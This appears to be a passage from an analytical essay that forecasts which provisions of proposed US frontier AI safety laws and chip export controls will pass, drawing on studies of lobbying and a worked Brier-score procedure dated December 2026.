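On November 19 Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules. Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Some Republicans had also defended state laws in 2025, so views on federal preemption of those laws don't split strictly along party lines.

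| Text | Preemption | Outside evaluation | Power to block a model | Liability and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | State laws on model development, for three years | Every six months; Commerce licenses evaluators and developers hire them | None | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July | State laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Yearly audit; the largest developers also hire licensed evaluators | Commerce order, with court review afterwards | Up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
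| Senate talks, September | State AI laws, extent not published | Disputed | Government can block a release, and the company can go to court | Duty of care; penalties not published |
| Anthropic's draft, October | State laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Evaluators register without a licence; developers pay them | Commerce must persuade a court first | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | None; states can go further | Outside check, details not published | Emergency authority for serious and immediate danger | Civil penalties |

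If the government assigned evaluators to developers, developers would have no incentive to shop for a lenient one. None of the published terms provide for this, and the licence is a substitute.

### Who took which position

| Group | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published its own blueprint two days earlier | None reported | None reported |
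| Anthropic | None reported | None reported | Wrote it |
| Google and Meta | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| LawAI's Charlie Bullock | Against it as written | Strong praise, with changes requested | Critical |
| Encode | None reported | Praise, with changes requested | Strongly critical |
| AVERI | Concerns from its policy director | Praise, with changes requested | None reported |
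| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Against | None reported | None reported |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Against the preemption | None reported | None reported |
| Tech Oversight Project | Against | None reported | None reported |
| State governments | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The companies' silence on the FRONTIER Act makes it hard to apply any of the four predictions. In Illinois, forecasters could see OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and the trade associations on the other. In Congress, the companies wrote their own proposals, so forecasters can compare the texts but can't tell whether a company would oppose or accept the Act.

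State officials organised quickly against the 2025 ban. If they oppose the FRONTIER Act too, their letters will probably come when a committee schedules a vote, so the blank row isn't evidence that they accept the bill.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

The bills on chip exports have moved faster than the safety bills. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that legislators were moving three measures on exports to China into the annual defence bill. The best known, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar Nvidia and other chip makers from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months.

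This provision clearly divides the industry. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measures (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Anthropic has long argued for strict controls, which would slow its Chinese competitors without reducing its own sales. Companies that buy chips can also gain, because chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American customers. In 2025 Amazon and Microsoft backed a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but negotiators left it out of that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

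Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chance that the bill passes is close to 1, and the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the provision is in the final text. Even a veto might not stop the bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. For the FRONTIER Act, both passage and the final text are uncertain, and its chance of passing on its own is small.

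On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three measures to the bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last legislator whose approval the measures needed, and reports that negotiators could release the full text within days. Neither chamber had voted on that text by December 5.

A scandal over Jensen Huang and national security broke in November and brought him before several committees. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the scandal may force the president to bargain. The scandal came too late to explain why the measures entered the bill in July, though it may have made Scott's decision easier.

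The ban would hurt Nvidia less than it seems to, because the administration already limits the company's sales to China to older chips, approved case by case. Nvidia would mainly lose the chance that Trump changes his mind. If it expected a 30% chance of being allowed to make sales that would earn $10 billion in profit during the 18 months, the ban would cost it $3 billion in expected profit. A statutory ban would also be harder to reverse than a licensing decision.

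Export controls raise no question of state power, and members of both parties want to restrain China, so legislators didn't have to offer the chip makers anything. The sponsors of the safety bills had to find terms that suited developers, safety groups, defenders of state law and a president who wanted preemption.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers in November, so their leaders will decide which bills reach the floor from January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, and Cantwell, who had concerns about his talks with Klobuchar, is in line to replace him.

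None of this depends on which companies support which provision, so a model of industry coalitions leaves it out.

The elections may affect who proposes a deal more than what it contains. On a scale of preemption from 0 (none) to 10 (overriding every state AI law), suppose Senate Democrats would accept at most 3 in return for strong federal duties, while Trump and the Republican senators needed to reach 60 votes would accept no less than 2. Any deal would then have to fall between 2 and 3 whichever party has the majority, with Republican leaders proposing 3 and Democratic leaders proposing 2. If Republicans insisted on at least 4, neither majority could pass a bill unless two-thirds of each chamber were willing to override a veto.

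Republicans have a reason to settle in December, before they lose control of the agenda, while Democrats have a reason to wait for better terms. Supporters of state law also lose little by waiting, since the California law stays in force and New York's takes effect in January. Something similar happened with net neutrality, where each side could expect to do better under the next majority. Another serious incident could make waiting look worse to both parties.

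### Scoring the predictions

Only the change in preemption between the June draft and the July bill is settled enough to score. The stronger-lobby prediction was wrong if the technology companies count as the stronger lobby, as they did in 2025, because they wanted the widest possible override and the July bill narrowed it. The other three predictions don't apply, because the companies didn't divide publicly over the clause, the change was between two drafts and didn't affect existing law, and preemption doesn't require companies to do anything.

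The ban on chip sales will be a better test, and a forecaster can record the scores in advance. The table treats Nvidia and AMD as the stronger lobby because they won in 2025. It also assumes most legislators want the ban, as the agreement between House and Senate leaders suggests.

| Prediction | If the ban becomes law | If negotiators drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger-lobby | Wrong | Right |
| Cancelling-lobbies | Right | Wrong |
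| Deadlock | Wrong | Right |
| Existing-practice | Right | Wrong |

The existing-practice row counts the current licensing policy as existing practice, because chip makers already can't sell the most advanced chips to China. If the row counted only voluntary practices, both of its scores would reverse.

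## Statistical evidence and a forecasting procedure

The cases so far are mostly famous bills, which are a poor sample. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, point out that scholars often study issues that reach the final stages of lawmaking because information about them is easier to find. Other political scientists have followed large samples of bills and policy disputes, including many that received little attention. Their results can give a forecaster a starting probability and some idea of how much weight to give lobbying.

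### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the issue he or she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

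After two years, policy was unchanged on 68 of the issues, and after four years it was unchanged on 58. Policy changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on 13.

The side with more money or connections did no better than the other. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the sides on eight kinds of resource, including lobbying budgets and campaign contributions, and the better-resourced side got what it wanted 45% to 56% of the time. The publisher's synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change* says resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. One reason is that rich groups attract rich opponents, and business interests opposed each other on most issues. Another is that rich and poor groups often lobby together.

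Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources, so this is weaker evidence for the cancelling-lobbies prediction than it looks. In seven of those, the richer side was defending existing policy, and it succeeded six times. In the other twelve, the richer side wanted change and got it five times. So money may matter when one side has far more of it, which is rare. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that the positions of a few entrenched groups can influence policy even if total spending on the two sides cancels out. A forecaster who accepts this would look at which side the most entrenched groups are on rather than at total spending.

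Most policies stayed as they were, as the deadlock prediction implies, but organised opposition may not be the reason. Among 107 sides that wanted change, opposition had no clear effect on success, though the estimate is compatible with anything from cutting the odds to a third to tripling them. Some proposals failed with no opponents. Nearly 100 business and consumer groups wanted to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone service, and nobody organised against them, but the tax survived the study period. Congress has time for few issues, so an AI bill that every company accepted would still probably fail.

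The president's position mattered much more. With other factors at typical values, a proposal had a 24% chance of changing policy within two years if the administration wasn't defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. When the administration wanted change, the chance that existing policy survived dropped from 88% to 29%. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, which would make both effects look larger than they are.

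None of this shows that lobbying is useless. Baumgartner and colleagues note that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. If banks won favourable rules on student loans decades ago, they only have to keep them.

### United business and mixed coalitions

In *American Business and Political Power*, a study of American lawmaking since the Second World War, the political scientist Mark Smith found that business tends to lose when it unites and is more likely to win when it is less cohesive, as Wilson (2001) summarises in a review of the same title. This is the reverse of what we would expect if opposed lobbies cancelled out, since a united industry should then be hard to beat. Smith explains that issues on which businesses unite, such as tax rates and air pollution, also get the most media attention. Unions and public interest groups then organise against business, and voters hear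 both sides.

The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws fits Smith's account, since a largely united industry lost after a very public fight. The dispute over a right to sue for privacy violations doesn't fit, because companies united against that right and mostly won. Wilson also warns that Smith relies too heavily on some of his statistics, given how hard public opinion is to measure.

Political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied which coalitions get bills through congressional committees. His data, described in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, cover interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things equal, and campaign contributions made no measurable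 difference.

Coalition diversity helped most when the parties shared power. That included 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled both chambers under a Republican president, as they will in 2027. Lorenz attributes the effect to committee chairs, who have little time and use a diverse coalition as a sign that a bill can pass. A safety bill backed by developers, insurers, unions and child-safety groups should therefore do better in committee than one with the same number of supporters from the technology industry alone, though a bill that gets through committee is still far from becoming law.

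Mixed coalitions may also have more influence after Congress passes a law, when an agency writes the detailed rules. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015, and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from coalitions that business dominated. Influence at this stage is hard to trace, however. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

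### Positions on every bill

Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require lobbyists to report whether they support or oppose a bill, which Congress doesn't. Butler and Miller used these reports to compare organisations' positions with what happened to the bills. Lobbying predicted the outcomes, especially lobbying against a bill. It strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it didn't predict how members of the responsible committees voted.

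This is the best support for the deadlock prediction. It also suggests that a forecaster should pay less attention to committee votes than to whether a bill gets a floor vote, which the 2022 privacy bill never did. The association is strong, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the failures. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effects. But the lobbyists offered legislators policy expertise, so the experiments don't rule out influence over which bills get a vote.

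### When business loses in Europe

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed the positions of 1,043 organisations on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue. They also placed the final outcome and the "reversion point", meaning what would have happened without a new law. An organisation's success is

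|its position − reversion point| − |its position − outcome|

In a dispute over tyre noise, manufacturers wanted no tighter limits, so their position was the same as the reversion point, 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, 100. The outcome was about 75, so manufacturers scored −75 and environmental groups +75.

Across all the issues, 39% of business organisations gained and 44% lost, while 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost. Business did better where organisations disagreed less (an average score of +9.6, compared with −8.7 where they disagreed more) and where the European Parliament was only consulted.

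These figures don't show that business lacks influence. The scores start from the Commission's proposal, so they miss anything that companies kept out of it. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen raise this objection themselves in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, makes the weaker claim that business is no more influential than other interests.

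The outcome was within ten points of the reversion point on only 27% of the European issues, while policy stayed the same on most issues in Washington. The samples differ, because the European one contains only formal proposals and the American one contains anything a lobbyist was working on. But the gap is consistent with the AI Act, where deadlock was usually the wrong forecast.

*The European Union Decides* (2006), an earlier project by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues, used the same kind of scale to compare models of bargaining between EU governments, the Commission and the Parliament. It tested them on 162 disputed issues from 66 proposals. Models based on formal voting procedure did poorly. An average of everyone's positions, weighted by their power and how much they cared about the issue, did about as well as any more complicated model.

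If one government with weight 24 wants 0, another with weight 18 wants 100, and the Commission, with weight 20, wants 70, the forecast is the weighted average, (0 + 1,800 + 1,400) / 62, or about 52. This method works for rules that vary by degree, such as a revenue threshold, but an average of 52 is little help in predicting whether the law will include an audit duty. The model also leaves out companies, which can affect the result only by moving a government's position.

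| Study | Stronger-lobby | Cancelling-lobbies | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | Weak support, when resources are very unequal | Supported | Right about outcomes, perhaps wrong about the cause |
| Smith | Contradicted for a united industry | Some support, since voters mattered | Not tested |
| Lorenz, in LegBranch | Contradicted if strength means money or size | Not tested | Not tested |
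| Butler and Miller | Some support | Not tested | Supported |
| Dür and colleagues | Contradicted | Some support, since outcomes moved toward officials' positions | Contradicted |
| Thomson and colleagues | Not tested | Some support | Contradicted |

The table has no column for the existing-practice prediction because none of these studies tested whether firms already did what a rule required.

### Forecasts from a bill's text and sponsors

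Computer scientists have instead trained models to predict whether a bill will advance. Tae Yano, Noah Smith and John Wilkerson (2012) predicted which bills in the US House would get out of committee. Adding the words of the bill to facts about the sponsor and the committee significantly reduced the errors.

John Nay (2017) predicted whether bills would become law. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, 2,513 (about 3.6%) became law. He trained his model on earlier Congresses and tested it on the next one, so it never had information from the future. When a bill was new, facts such as the sponsor's party were better predictors than the text. Once the bill had been through the process, its latest text was the better predictor, probably because legislators rewrite a bill only when it has a chance of passing. Using both always gave the best predictions.

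Neither model forecasts which provisions will survive. Today's large language models can read every version of a bill and estimate each provision's chance of surviving, but they are hard to test on old bills because their training data may include the outcomes. A fair test needs bills that legislators decided on after the training data ends.

Language models can already help collect positions. Tran and colleagues used a small 2025 model to extract information from 2,664 public comments on federal AI policy. It scored 0.89 out of 1 at finding authors' names and 0.70 at finding their affiliations. Newer models should do better, but a forecaster sorting companies into segments should check the affiliations by hand.

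Prediction markets such as Kalshi let people bet on whether a bill will become law by a given date. If a contract that pays $1 costs 14 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 14%. These contracts rarely cover single provisions. Traders already know which companies support a bill, so a forecaster who adjusts the market price for that support counts the same information twice.

### Why lobbying data mislead

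Companies mainly fight bills that threaten them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that a group's decision to spend money depends on its chance of success and on what its rivals do. These choices can distort the record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bills are serious. Serious bills pass 40% of the time without opposition and 20% of the time with it, and the other 900 pass 1% of the time. If companies oppose all the serious bills and none of the others, opposed bills pass 20% of the time and unopposed ones 1%. Opposed bills are then twenty times as likely to pass, even though opposition halves a serious bill's chance of passing.

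A company may also endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass and wants credit or a say in the negotiations, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have done in Illinois. Such an endorsement is evidence that the bill will pass even if it changes no votes, so a forecaster can still use it. But a campaigner who assumes that it helped pass the bill may overestimate what a similar endorsement would achieve elsewhere.

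The hardest problem is that officials may soften a rule before anyone records a position. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, model an agency that wants a certain strictness, an industry that wants none, and lobbying that is costly for both. Their formula for the outcome is

final strictness = agency's preferred strictness − β / 2α

where β is how much the agency suffers from being lobbied and α is how costly lobbying is for the industry. If the agency wants 10, α is 1 and β is 4, the final rule has a strictness of 8. The agency gets there by proposing 16, because it expects the industry to lobby the rule down by 8. If β is 20, the agency proposes nothing, the industry doesn't lobby, and the industry gets exactly what it wanted.

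Comparing the first and final texts would be misleading in both cases. In one, the rule counts as heavily weakened, although it ended up close to what the agency wanted. In the other, the industry's complete success leaves no record. The model concerns agencies, but a bill's sponsor may reason the same way. Forecasters can partly correct for this by using as a baseline what the sponsor proposed in public before drafting began, or similar laws elsewhere.

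### The procedure

1. **Base rate.** Write the question so that a stranger could settle it, with a deadline. Then find how often similar things happen. A single bill in Congress has a chance of roughly 4%, but a policy that several bills could carry has a better one.
2. **Segments' positions.** Record who supports and opposes each provision, with dates, and what each side already does. Keep companies separate from their associations. Wilson's review also covers a book by Cathie Jo Martin, who found from hundreds of interviews that small firms tend to have more say than large ones in bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce. An association that compromises also risks losing members to a rival.
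3. **Veto points.** List everyone who can stop the bill and what they have said about it, and give those statements more weight than companies' positions.
4. **Adjustment.** Decide how much likelier the evidence would be if the bill were going to pass than if it were going to fail, and multiply the odds by that number.
5. **Scoring.** When the deadline comes, square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better.

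A bill with a 5% base rate of passage has odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a large developer endorses it, and that such companies endorse 60% of the bills that pass and 20% of those that fail. An endorsement is three times as likely for a bill that passes, so the odds rise to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. The forecast's Brier score, which is its squared error, would be about 0.019 if the bill fails and 0.75 if it passes.

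If the bill failed, a forecaster who ignored the endorsement and stayed at 5% would have a Brier score of 0.0025, better than one who moved to 14%. One result therefore can't show whether the adjustment was wise. If 14% is correct, adjusting improves the average score by only about 0.007 per bill, and it would take roughly 250 independent forecasts to distinguish that gain from luck (at two standard errors). Congress won't vote on that many frontier safety bills. State legislators introduce far more AI bills, but many are copied from one another, so they don't count as independent.

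Evidence from several sources often overlaps. If three companies endorse a bill because the governor has promised to sign it, multiplying the odds once for each endorsement counts the governor's promise three times.

### A forecast made on December 5, 2026

The forecast covers only laws enacted during the new Congress, which opens on January 3, 2027 and ends two years later. If the outgoing Congress passes a frontier safety law in its last weeks, the forecast is void.

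The first stage is to estimate the probability that Congress will enact any law that puts binding safety duties on frontier developers. The closest base rate comes from Baumgartner and colleagues, who found significant change within two years on 17 of 98 issues. Applying it here is a judgement, because some of those changes came from agencies, not Congress. Adjusting it for current evidence is also a judgement. Members of both parties have written bills, OpenAI and Anthropic want a federal law, and the president wants one that overrides state laws. But the September talks failed over details, and Democrats may prefer to wait for better terms. Together, this evidence seems about twice as likely if a law is coming as if it isn't, which raises the odds from 17:81 to 34:81, or a probability of about 30%.

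The chances of clearing each veto point give a rough check on the 30%. If a bill has a 65% chance of passing the House, a 55% chance of then passing the Senate, and an 80% chance that the president then signs it or Congress overrides his veto, its chance of becoming law is about 29%. All three inputs are guesses. They should not be multiplied by the 30%, because the base rate already reflects bills that died at these stages.

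The chances in the middle column are also judgement.

| Provision | Chance it is in the text, if a law passes | Chance it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit or evaluation of any kind | 70% | 21% |
| Evaluation by licensed evaluators | 30% | 9% |
| Power to block a model, by order or through a court | 50% | 15% |
| Blocking order that takes effect before a court rules | 20% | 6% |
| Override of state laws on frontier safety | 60% | 18% |
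| Override of most state AI laws | 10% | 3% |

Outside audits have the highest probability because Illinois already requires them, OpenAI and Anthropic supported that law, and nearly every federal proposal in 2026 included some outside check. The probability is still well below certainty because California and New York both dropped audits at a late stage. A requirement for licensed evaluators is less likely, since Anthropic left licensing out of its own draft and OpenAI preferred the Illinois audit to stricter evaluations in Massachusetts.

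Most of the 2026 proposals also let the government block a model. Developers don't already submit to anything like this voluntarily, which makes such a power less likely to pass. But they may welcome a statute that gives them a hearing, which Anthropic didn't get in June. They have the most reason to resist a statute that lets an order take effect before a court rules.

Any federal law would probably preempt some state AI laws, because the president is unlikely to sign one that doesn't. A law that overrides most of them is unlikely, because a Democratic Congress would have to pass it and state officials of both parties fought the 2025 ban.

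The president's position could change these numbers more than any company's. If the administration publicly opposed binding duties, and the effect were as large as Baumgartner and colleagues' estimates suggest, the odds of a law would fall to about a fifth of their current level. The chance of a law would drop from 30% to about 8%, and the chance of an audit duty from 21% to about 6%. A serious AI accident would probably raise the chances of all six provisions, but it is unclear by how much.

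If no law passes by January 3, 2029, the scores for an audit duty, a blocking power and an override of state safety laws will be 0.044, 0.023 and 0.032. These would count as only one result, because the same failure would have settled all three. The middle column would remain untested, since it applies only if a law passes. Laws that several states pass in the same two years could test similar estimates for audits.
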